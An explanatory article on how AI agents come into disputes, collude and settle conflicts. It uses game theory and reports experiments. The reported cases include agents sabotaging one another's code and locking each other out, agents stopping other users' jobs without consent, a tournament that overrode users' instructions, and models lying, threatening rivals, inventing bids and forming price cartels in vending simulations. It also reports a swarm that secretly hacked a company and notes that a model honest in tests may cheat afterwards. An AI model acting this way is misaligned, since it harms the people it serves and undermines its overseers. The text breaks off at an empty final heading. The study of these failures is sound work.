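# Arbitration, cooperation and collusion among AI systems

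## What disputes and peace between AI systems mean

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task for someone over many steps, using tools and sending messages as it goes. Agents now buy, sell, negotiate and edit shared files, sometimes with other agents. Disputes between AI systems are disagreements that arise from these dealings, such as over a payment, who may change a file, or a resource that both want. Peace between them means that they avoid such disagreements or end them with little loss, by bargaining, keeping agreements or accepting a third party's ruling, or because other agents watch them and punish misconduct. Some people propose that AI systems should mostly prevent and settle disputes themselves, since agents act too fast and are too numerous for people to referee each case.

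Suppose a small firm's AI agent orders a cleaned-up customer database from another firm's agent for forty dollars. When the file arrives, the buying agent finds a third of the records missing, calls the work defective and refuses to pay. The selling agent replies that the order never covered those records. Each agent is doing what its owner wants, and no human has read the order, the file or the messages. The agents could negotiate a partial payment, or the marketplace could have its own agent rule on such disputes. A person could also decide, but an hour of their time would cost more than the forty dollars.

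*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a test of a similar dispute. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent both claimed money in escrow (a deposit that a third party holds until a deal is complete), and a platform's agent had to rule. The two sides had given different tracking numbers for the parcel. The platform's policy forbids paying the seller in that case, so its agent rightly blocked the payout. The seller's agent then claimed that its parcel had gone to the postcode on the order, which under the policy would also rule out a refund. The platform's agent accepted this claim without proof and put the money on hold, when it should have refunded the buyer. In this single case, the agent noticed that something was wrong but failed to act on it correctly, and a judge needs to do both.

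Even a good judge can lack evidence. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well merchants' websites serve purchasing agents, points out that when an agent decides to buy, only the agent has a record of the terms displayed. Existing payment protocols record what the person authorised and sign the transaction, but they do not cover the decision that led to it. In the database case, a judge could establish that an order existed without knowing what the buying agent had read when it placed the order.

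### Agents, principals and where they meet

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue any text it receives. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain how such a model becomes an agent. Software around the model runs a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out with the available tools, and the model observes the result and plans again. A system without this loop, such as a chatbot that answers one question and stops, is not an agent by their definition.

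An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in this sense. Whether two agents share a principal matters a great deal. A coding assistant that starts five helper agents has created a group with a single principal, who can change their instructions or switch them all off. The buyer and the seller of the database have different principals with different interests. Making each agent more faithful to its own principal does not remove that difference and may sharpen it.

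As of mid-2026, according to the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted, firms seldom connect agents to one another by design. Agents instead meet by accident, when those working for different people open the same document, calendar or codebase. Consumers' agents have also begun to act as customers of services that other companies' agents run. Agents can also meet in markets. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a December 2025 experiment, copies of the company's Claude model traded employees' belongings for a week, each with 100 dollars to spend, and struck 186 deals for real goods. This was an easy test, since colleagues at one firm have little reason to cheat each other. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) examines an AI-only social network where, in February 2026, an agent posted about the harder case of a buyer who pays for a service and never receives it, and advertised a network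 of neutral arbitrators as the remedy.

Who can settle a dispute depends on how much governance the two agents share, and Reid and colleagues sort deployments on that basis. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can overrule them. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as traders on a marketplace do, and the rules can name a judge. In open environments, no central authority exists. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) treats shared rules, including rules for adjudicating conflicts, as part of what makes a population of agents a society. By that standard, agents that negotiate across the open internet through improvised channels do not form a society. If the database changed hands there, a judge would have only the power that both sides had agreed to beforehand.

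### Three failures and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues name three ways groups of agents go wrong: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They distinguish these by whether the agents' goals agree and whether anyone wanted the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate by agents with identical goals, such as teammates who win or lose together. Agents that each want the same prize for themselves are rivals, so their failures to cooperate are not miscoordination. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which cars yield to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on Indian rules, under which they yield to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Agents that have time to talk can easily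 avoid this problem if one announces its move and the rest follow, since none of them gains by lying.

Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate and this harms them or others. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. One such assistant is convenient for its user, but if everyone had one, the restaurants would fill with excess bookings and nobody could get a table. Formally, they define conflict as an outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off.

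Collusion is cooperation that harms someone outside the group and that the agents' principals did not want or the rules of the setting did not allow. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28 per cent in places with two competing stations, and by an average of 9 per cent wherever a station had any competitor. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to keep prices up at drivers' expense. The programs were far simpler than language-model agents.

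Better models should make miscoordination rarer, because it stems from a lack of skill. Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as models improve, since a more capable agent also pursues a selfish aim more capably. They add seven risk factors, conditions that can bring on any of the failures:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another does not, as a seller knows the true state of its goods.
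- Network effects: a small change in the agents, or in who is connected to whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training, competition and customers' choices favour agents with bad habits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents adapt to one another in feedback loops that are hard to predict.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss deals that would help both, while agents that can make them can also make believable threats.
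- Emergent agency: a group shows goals or abilities that no member has alone.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents are open to kinds of attack that a single system does not face.

When the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, published the report in February 2025, its summary, *New Report*, said that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. That judgement quickly became outdated. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) lists three prominent cases from a single year, including a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company.

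### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is game theory's standard model of why two agents can end up in a conflict that neither wanted. It is named after a story in which the police offer each of two prisoners leniency for betraying the other. The database sale has the same structure if both sides must choose before they see what the other has done. The seller can do sound work or pass off a defective file, and the buyer can pay or find a pretext not to. Cooperating means dealing honestly, and defecting means cheating. Each cell lists the buyer's payoff first.

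| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Buyer defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the seller does honest work, the buyer gets 4 by paying and 6 by cheating. If the seller cheats, the buyer gets 0 by paying and 1 by cheating. The buyer does better by cheating in both cases, and the seller faces the same payoffs. So both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 4 each by dealing honestly. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, so more intelligence does not by itself help.

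The outcome 1, 1 is a conflict by the Pareto test, since both parties would prefer 4, 4. The outcome 6, 0 passes the test, because every alternative would leave the successful cheat worse off. But the test detects only waste, not unfairness, and the seller who went unpaid still has a grievance. Anyone who designs a way to settle disputes has to deal with both.

When two agents trade repeatedly, one that cheats gains once, but a partner who remembers will stop dealing honestly with it, and it loses the higher profit that honest trades would have brought later. Suppose that after each sale there is a chance *p* that the two will meet again, and that each cooperates until the other cheats and then cheats for good. Honest dealing brings 4 in every round, for an expected total of 4/(1 − *p*). Cheating brings 6 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 6 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Honest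 dealing earns at least as much as cheating whenever *p* is 0.4 or more. At *p* = 0.9, honest dealing brings 40 and cheating 15. At *p* = 0.2, honest dealing brings 5 and cheating 6.25.

The result depends on conditions that agents may not meet. Each agent must be able to see what the other did and recognise the other next time. Reid and colleagues note that agents' identities are transient, and that threats such as dismissal or liability do not work on them. An agent that can disappear and return under a new name has no future trade to lose, unless its record attaches to its principal. If both agents know which round is the last, they will cheat in it, so they have no reason to be honest in the round before, and so on back to the first. Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two agents that each expect to be cheated have no reason to begin. Cooperation can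 also harm others, as when two petrol stations in a repeated game choose not to undercut each other and drivers pay more.

### Cooperative AI as a field

Researchers have studied groups of interacting programs since the 1970s, at first in simulations and from the 1990s in work on auctions, markets and automated negotiation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed bringing the research relevant to cooperation together as a separate field. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, and they wrote the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They argued that AI research had concentrated on making single systems smarter and had neglected how well groups solve shared problems. They also asked for more work on mixed motives, where agents' interests partly clash, because trust, deception and commitment become problems in those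 cases.

Dafoe and colleagues organised the field around four capabilities and illustrated them with self-driving cars. Understanding is the ability to grasp what others want, believe and can do, such as whether a pedestrian who is looking at a phone has noticed the car. Communication includes reading a police officer's wave. Commitment is the ability to make a promise that others can rely on. For example, a driver will let another car into the lane if that car is sure to move on. Institutions are the rules and bodies that steer a whole population, from informal norms to congestion charges and courts. In the database dispute, understanding and communication might clear up what the order meant. If the two sides understand each other perfectly and still disagree, they need commitment or an institution. Dafoe and colleagues also noted that skill at cooperating can be used to shut others out,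 and that some of the same abilities can be used for coercion.

The Cooperative AI Foundation now funds and convenes much of this work through grants, doctoral fellowships and summer schools. Its blog announced its first chief executive in September 2026. On 11 June 2026, the Foundation joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Google.org in a call for research proposals worth up to 10 million dollars. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) sets out four priorities: realistic test environments; the science of agent networks; infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitment; and methods to oversee whole populations of agents. Single awards run to 1 million dollars, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. It explains that the call came at this time because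 most groups of agents still answer to one principal, but mixed groups are beginning to appear. Applications closed on 8 August, with decisions due in the autumn.

### Party, third party, police

In proposals for peace among AI systems, an agent can be a party to a settlement, a third party that settles other agents' disputes, or a monitor that checks for violations.

A party bargains for its principal and accepts or rejects terms, as the agents in Project Deal did. The most important thing about a party is whether the other side can rely on its word, which depends partly on its training. Anderson recounts that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to refuse refunds and do worse things in a simulated market. The behaviour disappeared once the company removed that training.

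A third party may be a mediator, which agents let choose their actions for them, or an arbiter, whose decision they have agreed to accept. *CyberJurors* (2026) uses language models as jurors in disputes over second-hand goods. Each juror reads both sides' claims and an analysis of their evidence, sees how some of the other jurors voted in the previous round, and finds for the buyer or the seller. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes doing without judgement altogether. It argues that because nobody can sue an agent, the money should be held in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically when the supplier submits a cryptographic proof that the work is complete. This works for a computation that a program can check, but not for the missing records, where the two sides disagree about what "complete" meant.

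The argument from speed applies most directly to policing. Reid and colleagues observe that a failure can spread through a group of agents faster than a human can intervene, and that oversight built for human-paced decisions becomes overloaded. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) therefore asks for continuous monitoring and automated containment that work as fast as the systems they watch. Mutual policing goes further by having agents report and sanction one another. It fails if they side with one another instead. The swarm that attacked another company is a discouraging example, because when Anderson wrote in late August 2026, there was no public evidence that any of its members had tried to report or stop the others.

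## How AI agents come into conflict, and when they settle it themselves

Both sides lose something by fighting, so there is usually a settlement that both would have preferred. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states that know this still go to war. Setting aside wars that begin in anger or error, he found three reasons that even leaders who calculate well might fight: private information, the inability to make binding promises, and stakes that nobody can divide. These reasons apply to any two parties that can either bargain or fight, including software agents.

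### The numbers behind a failed bargain

Suppose two agents that work for different firms both want a block of computing time worth 100. They can agree on a split, or fight by trying to push each other off the machine. The winner gets the whole block, but each side loses 20 by fighting. If the odds are even, each side expects 50 − 20 = 30 from a fight. Any split that gives each side more than 30 is better for both.

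Now suppose each agent believes it would win 80 per cent of the time. Each expects 80 − 20 = 60 from a fight and will not accept less. The two demands total 120, but there is only 100 to share. The agents cannot both be right about their chances, but each acts sensibly on what it believes.

| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Least that each accepts | Splits that both accept |
|---|---|---|
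| 50% | 30 | anything from 30–70 to 70–30 |
| 70% | 50 | 50–50 only |
| 80% | 60 | none |

In general, an acceptable split exists as long as the two estimates add up to no more than 140 per cent. Avoiding a fight saves the agents 40 between them, which can offset up to 40 points of excess confidence. There is less room for agreement when fighting does less damage. If each side lost only 5 by fighting, whoever won, the estimates could add up to no more than 110 per cent. An agent that can sabotage a rival with almost no loss to itself has little to gain from settling.

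Fearon's problem of private information can stop the agents from correcting their estimates by sharing what they know. Each may know things about its own strength that the other cannot see, and each gains by exaggerating. If an agent convinces its rival that it would win 80 per cent of the time, the rival expects 20 − 20 = 0 from a fight and should accept almost any share. Since each knows that the other has a reason to bluff, neither can believe the other's claims, even when they are true.

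A commitment problem can cause a fight even when both sides have full information. Suppose the odds are even today, but next month one agent will have better tools and will win 90 per cent of the time. Its rival would then expect 10 − 20 = −10 from a fight and would have to accept whatever the stronger agent offered. Both would prefer a lasting even split to a fight, but nothing would hold the stronger agent to that promise next month. The rival therefore does better to fight today, for an expected 50 − 20 = 30.

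Stakes are indivisible when one side must get everything. The other side then gets 0, which is less than the 30 it could expect from a fight. Fearon doubted that this often causes wars, because the winner can usually compensate the loser, or the two can draw lots. A coin toss, for example, gives each side an expected 50. But after the toss, the loser has nothing and could still expect 30 from a fight, so the toss prevents a fight only if something binds the loser to the result.

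### What changes when the parties are AI systems

Jesse Clifton applied this theory to AI in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2019–2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale. Clifton worried that powerful AI systems might make destructive threats against one another and carry them out. Greater intelligence would not rule this out, just as it does not rule out mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

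The agenda points out that AI systems, unlike states, might be able to let each other read the code that determines their behaviour. This could reveal private information and prove that a promise is genuine, but it could also make extortion easier by proving that a threat is genuine. One defence Clifton discusses is a surrogate goal. Designers make an agent respond to threats against something its principal cares little about as strongly as to threats against what its principal values. A blackmailer then has no reason to prefer the damaging threat, and if it carries out the other one, the principal loses little.

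Clifton also asked how training methods affect AI systems' behavior in conflicts, and how people would bargain through AI delegates. When he wrote, no AI system could work alone on a software project for hours, so researchers could study these questions only in theory or in simple games. They can now put capable agents in conflict and observe how they behave.

### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had access to one Python program, the backend of a web service. Anthropic told one copy to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

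With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, cut off one another's access and disguised their own programs, and the sabotage became more aggressive over time. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent gave up.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict, by standing down or by some other means.
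- Not settled: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Most episodes with the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly reached a settlement within two hours. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98 per cent) ended in a truce.

In many of the truces, the agents recognised that the others had different orders and were not hostile. They left written apologies, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". These truces partly fit Fearon's account of private information, since each agent knew its own orders and the others did not. Unlike a party that bluffs about its strength, an agent had little to gain by hiding its orders, so explaining them could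 help. But explaining them did not make the stakes divisible, because the service could run on only one of the rewritten programs. The agents that asked for a human turned to someone who could change the orders.

The 98 per cent figure covers only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 that Anthropic counted as truces, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. A locked-out agent can no longer fight, so it has to accept terms it might otherwise refuse. Even after it regains access, it faces a rival that can shut it out again. Outside a test, a lockout could also stop the work of people outside the dispute. One copy of Mythos Preview noted that revoking the others' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would make the service unusable.

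Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not always better at coordinating, and that they may resort to force sooner. It suspects that two things help agents make peace: considering the other agents' point of view, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do, and having the judgement to stop and ask a human when the situation is unclear. The models it compared differ in many ways, so the experiment cannot show how much either factor contributed.

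*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, notes that the researchers deliberately assigned contradictory tasks and gave every agent full administrative control. These two conditions seldom occur together in normal use, so the results show how a conflict can escalate and end, but not how often agents get into one. All the agents were also copies of the same model. In Anthropic's other experiments, copies tended to make the same choices, so they may also agree on a compromise more easily than agents from different companies would.

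### The tournaments

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest that nobody had suggested to them. They built the program in each of the three languages, measured how well each version performed and agreed to keep the winner. Like the coin toss in the worked example, the contest gave them a way to award a prize that they could not divide.

Unlike a coin toss, a contest favours whoever is best at what it measures. In the case Anthropic describes, the Rust agent proposed an "objective, verifiable criterion" and noted in its private reasoning that Rust would probably win. It called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing the measure for its own benefit. Rust programs are generally fast, so a performance test suited the Rust agent. A test of how easily the owners' programmers could maintain the new version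 might have produced a different winner. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result, handed over the codebase and abandoned their users' instructions.

The choice of criterion can put one side at a large disadvantage. Suppose two agents are considering a contest for the prize of 100, and one knows that the chosen measure gives it a 90 per cent chance of winning. The other can expect only 10 from the contest, compared with 30 from a fight at even odds. It would refuse if it knew the odds and cared only about carrying out its own instructions. It might still accept if it misjudged the odds, considered sabotage wrong or disliked prolonging the conflict. The last two reasons are good ones, but a less scrupulous agent can exploit them by proposing a contest that looks fair.

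The Rust agent's conduct is hard to call dishonest. It proposed a relevant measure that the others could check, and people in negotiations also argue for standards that suit them. But it did not share its forecast, which the other agents needed to judge the offer. Agents could reduce this problem by agreeing on the measure before knowing which language each would represent, or by letting someone outside the dispute choose it.

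### Whether a peace that no principal approved is a success

The instructions in Anthropic's experiment contradicted one another, so two of the three users would be disappointed whatever happened. The tournament ended the sabotage and chose a winner for a reason that a human could check. The owners could also reverse the choice of language later, with some effort. This should encourage anyone who wants AI systems to settle their own disputes, because the aim is to avoid making agents wait for a human at every clash.

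*The Agents Called a Truce* takes the opposite view. It argues that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded, because neither user saw the deal and it left out what they wanted. One user might have wanted Go because the whole team already knew it, and no performance test would reveal that. The paper warns that smooth coordination can make things worse when the agents' aims have drifted from what their users asked for. A concession is also easier to overlook than a fight. Someone will notice if the agents are still fighting after four hours, but a tidy program in the wrong language may go into service before anyone asks why.

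The disagreement is easier to resolve if one separates stopping the fight from deciding whose instructions prevail. No user had asked for sabotage, so the agents needed nobody's permission to stop it, but the choice of language belonged to the users. Similarly, lawyers may negotiate for a client, but the client normally decides whether to accept a settlement. By this standard, the agents that stopped fighting, repaired the damage and asked for a human acted correctly. The agents that held a tournament ended the fight well but then made a decision that belonged to the users.

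A principal can, however, give an agent permission in advance. The owner of the buying agent in the forty-dollar database dispute could allow it to concede up to ten dollars without asking. A user who prefers Go could say whether another language would do. *The Agents Called a Truce* proposes that rules beyond the agents' control should determine who may change a goal, who may halt the work and who decides whether the result is acceptable. It also points out that a central coordinator with real authority could have prevented the fight by choosing one language before the work began. This works only where somebody has authority over all the agents.

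### Competition for shared resources

Contradictory orders are an extreme case. More often, different users' agents will share a resource that is too small to meet everyone's needs, though a reasonable compromise exists. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested such situations in 77 scenarios with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and they all shared a budget of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure use of their models. In one example, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. The agents could send messages, start jobs, and stop or shrink any job, including other researchers' jobs.

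Agents built on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. The gap between the models is large, but the exact rates are somewhat uncertain because Sonnet 5 also judged whether the affected agent had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

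Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. The budget could not cover every job, so stopping an unimportant one left tokens for an important one. The owner of the stopped job could still fairly complain that nobody had asked them. But restraint alone did not produce agreement. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved only 30 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 64 per cent when a single Opus 5 agent served all the users. As teams of Sonnet 5 grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

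A token budget is easy to divide, so indivisible stakes cannot explain these results. The main problem seems to have been that no agent took responsibility for ranking the jobs. Claude teams of every size did better when Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 even outperformed the single agent that served everyone.

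In a separate experiment, Anthropic had swarms of agents build computer games and found that naming one agent chief executive made little difference. The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce* attributes this to the chief executive having no real powers. But some of the leads in *Worse Together* could only give advice, and they still helped. A clear rule for ranking competing claims may therefore be enough when agents are willing to follow it. Agents with contradictory orders, like the three in the codebase, would have more reason to ignore an adviser.

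Some clashes arose simply because an agent acted before reading its messages. In another set of scenarios, personal assistants put together a shared food order, restaurant reservation or trip booking, and one user had a special request, such as only a side dish. At least one agent acted against the request in 65 to 77 per cent of episodes, depending on the model. The agent that completed the order or booking had almost always been sent the request, but the message had reached the text it was working from before it acted in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. The researchers then reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1 per cent of these reruns, compared with 45.5 per cent of reruns without the rule. Ignored and unread requests look the same to the user, but a judge is needed only when an agent has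 ignored the request.

More communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic, each patient's agent tried to get an urgent appointment in a full calendar. Opus 5 agents succeeded in 69.5 per cent of cases when they could message one another and in 81.0 per cent when they could not. The agents could read shared patient notes in both versions, so the comparison does not show that they can manage without any way to share information.

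### Rivals in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending-machine business and tries to make as much money as possible. A later version, Vending-Bench Arena, is designed to make several agents compete, with each running its own machine at the same location, according to Futurism. The agents can undercut one another's prices, trade and make agreements.

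Anderson reports that Claude refused refunds, lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated market. Anthropic blamed training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and left out both for Opus 4.8. The misbehavior then stopped, which is stronger evidence than a correlation that the training was responsible. But this result does not show which kind of training contributed more, and successive models also differ in other ways.

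Training against exploitation could have this effect because an agent that learns to guard against cheats may come to treat an honest customer's refund request as another attempt to take its money. Removing the training also causes problems. Opus 4.8 did worse on Vending-Bench than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, partly because it was less robust against hostile agents. According to Anderson, one of the main difficulties in training agents to deal with one another is making them hard to exploit without making them aggressive.

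But an agent does not always have to be ruthless to win. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena even though it refunded every customer who asked and Opus 4.7 refunded none. However, GPT-5.5 did take part in price cartels.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 returned to deceptive tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely given up. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had offered a lower price. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. The plan would have created a commitment problem like the one in the worked example, because a rival that accepted good terms at first would have had no protection once it depended on Fable 5.

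Claude Opus 5 then set a record on Vending-Bench while inventing supplier bids, ignoring refunds and breaking truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Yet Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had its best results so far on an automated audit of behaviour, and in the token-budget test it was the only model that never interfered with another user's job without consent. Good behaviour in one setting is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in another, particularly when the second rewards an agent for beating its rivals.

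Broken truces between sellers are also harder to judge than broken truces between programmers. Customers gain when a seller breaks an agreement not to undercut its rivals, but everyone loses when it breaks an agreement to stop sabotaging them. Before agreeing to either kind of truce, an agent has to consider what would stop the other side from breaking it once that became profitable.

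## Mediators and binding agreements

An agreement to cooperate is safer when neither side can gain by breaking it. A third party can bring this about even if the agents remain selfish, either by acting for them or by moving money between them. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz defined a mediator as a party that agents may ask to act on their behalf, and *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopted this definition to test language models. The mediator publishes beforehand what it will do in every case, sees which agents have delegated to it, and then acts for them. It cannot restrict the moves of agents that don't delegate.

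### A mediator in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the buyer and the seller in the database version of the prisoner's dilemma can also delegate their choices to a mediator. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on behalf of that agent. Each cell lists the buyer's payoff first.

| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects | Seller delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
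| Buyer cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| Buyer defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Buyer delegates | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

If the seller cooperates on its own, the buyer gets 6 by delegating or defecting and 4 by cooperating. If the seller defects on its own, the buyer gets 1 by delegating or defecting and 0 by cooperating. If the seller delegates, the buyer gets 4 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Delegating is therefore never worse for the buyer than acting on its own, and it is better whenever the seller delegates too. The seller faces the same payoffs.

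The buyer doesn't need to trust the seller for this to work. If the buyer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the seller will delegate, and expects the seller to cheat otherwise, its expected payoff is 1.3 from delegating and 1 from defecting.

Mutual delegation is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its choice alone. It is also what Monderer and Tennenholtz called a strong mediated equilibrium, a stricter standard under which no group of agents can all gain by changing their choices together. Here the only group is the pair, and no cell gives both agents more than 4. Arrangements this stable rarely exist without a mediator. According to *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that several kinds of mediator guarantee them.

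However, mutual defection is still an equilibrium. An agent that is certain the other will defect gets 1 whether or not it delegates, so it has no reason to change. Tewolde and colleagues point out that contracts, repeated play and reputation systems can also support cooperation among selfish agents without ruling out the bad outcome.

A sponsor could break the tie by promising 1 to any agent that delegates alone. Delegating would then earn an agent 7, 2 or 4, depending on what the other agent did, while defecting would earn it 6, 1 or 1. Both agents would delegate if they believed the promise, so the sponsor would never have to pay. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved a general version of this result, in which promised payments make each agent's equilibrium strategy its best choice whatever the others do.

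### Agents that read each other's code

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that software agents could cooperate without a mediator if they could read each other's code. Each owner submits a program that decides how to act after reading the other owner's program. The programs are in program equilibrium if no owner would gain by replacing only its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, both owners could submit this program: cooperate if the other program is identical to this one; otherwise defect. Both programs then cooperate, and each owner gets a payoff of 4. If one owner submits a different program, the other owner's program defects, and the owner who switched gets at most 1.

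This equilibrium is fragile. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out, two programs written to cooperate will defect on each other if their wording differs even trivially. One remedy is a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program to see what it would do. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but the chain ends after 20 runs on average.

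*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical proof instead. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program of this type that defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Nobody can exploit this program as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

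Two copies of the program cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that the copies cooperate. If a proof of it existed, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The theorem's condition therefore holds, and the proof exists.

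Language models do not fit this scheme well. Their behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and no one can read through them to learn whether a model will keep a promise. Many companies also keep the weights secret.

An agent could test another by asking it questions, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. If each agent can change how it acts in the real deal without changing anything the other observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. A model that is honest in tests and cheats afterwards is such an agent, so testing deters cheating only if the model cannot tell the real deal from a test.

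Language models can get around the problem by writing short programs that play for them, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). The other side can read such a program even though it cannot read the model. But somebody has to make sure that the program, not the model, makes the final move.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) develops the idea that agents might also cooperate based on how similar they are. An agent may know that another runs on the same model and expect it to choose the same way. This could help copies of one model cooperate, but it would help less with agents from different companies, which are the most likely to have conflicting interests.

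### Contracts with side payments

Under a contract, agents still choose their own moves, but the contract changes their payoffs. Say a buyer and a seller agree that whoever cheats must pay the other 3. If the seller is honest, the buyer gets 4 by dealing honestly and 6 − 3 = 3 by cheating. If the seller cheats, the buyer gets 0 + 3 = 3 by dealing honestly and 1 by cheating, since the two payments cancel. Honesty is now the better choice whatever the other side does. The payment must be more than 2, the extra profit from cheating an honest partner.

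*Get It in Writing* (2022) gives learning agents contracts of this kind, which any agent may propose or veto. Consent matters because, as Tewolde and colleagues note, economists have shown that players in the prisoner's dilemma do not end up cooperating when each side promises payments separately.

Side payments can also achieve outcomes that a mediator cannot. In an example adapted from Tewolde and colleagues, one agent can spend an hour on its own work and gain 1, or help a second agent, which then gains 10 while the first gains nothing. If the second agent promises to pay 5 for the help, the first helps and both end up with 5. A mediator could not arrange this, because without payments no combination of moves gives the first agent more than 1.

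What triggers the payment also matters. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers an outside party that pays just enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and finds that mutual defection remains one too. In the database game, a bonus of 3 for each agent when both are honest would raise their payoffs to 7, more than the 6 from cheating an honest partner. But an agent whose partner cheats would still get 0 for being honest and 1 for cheating. The contract in which cheats pay their victims avoids this problem because it compensates an honest agent whose partner cheats.

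The main difficulty is writing the contract. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) observes that agents would find it burdensome to specify terms for every combination of actions in every situation, and prefers contracts that only transfer rewards. Even those contracts must specify what triggers a transfer. In the database dispute, a penalty for missing records would help only if the contract made clear which records the order covered.

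### How language models use these mechanisms

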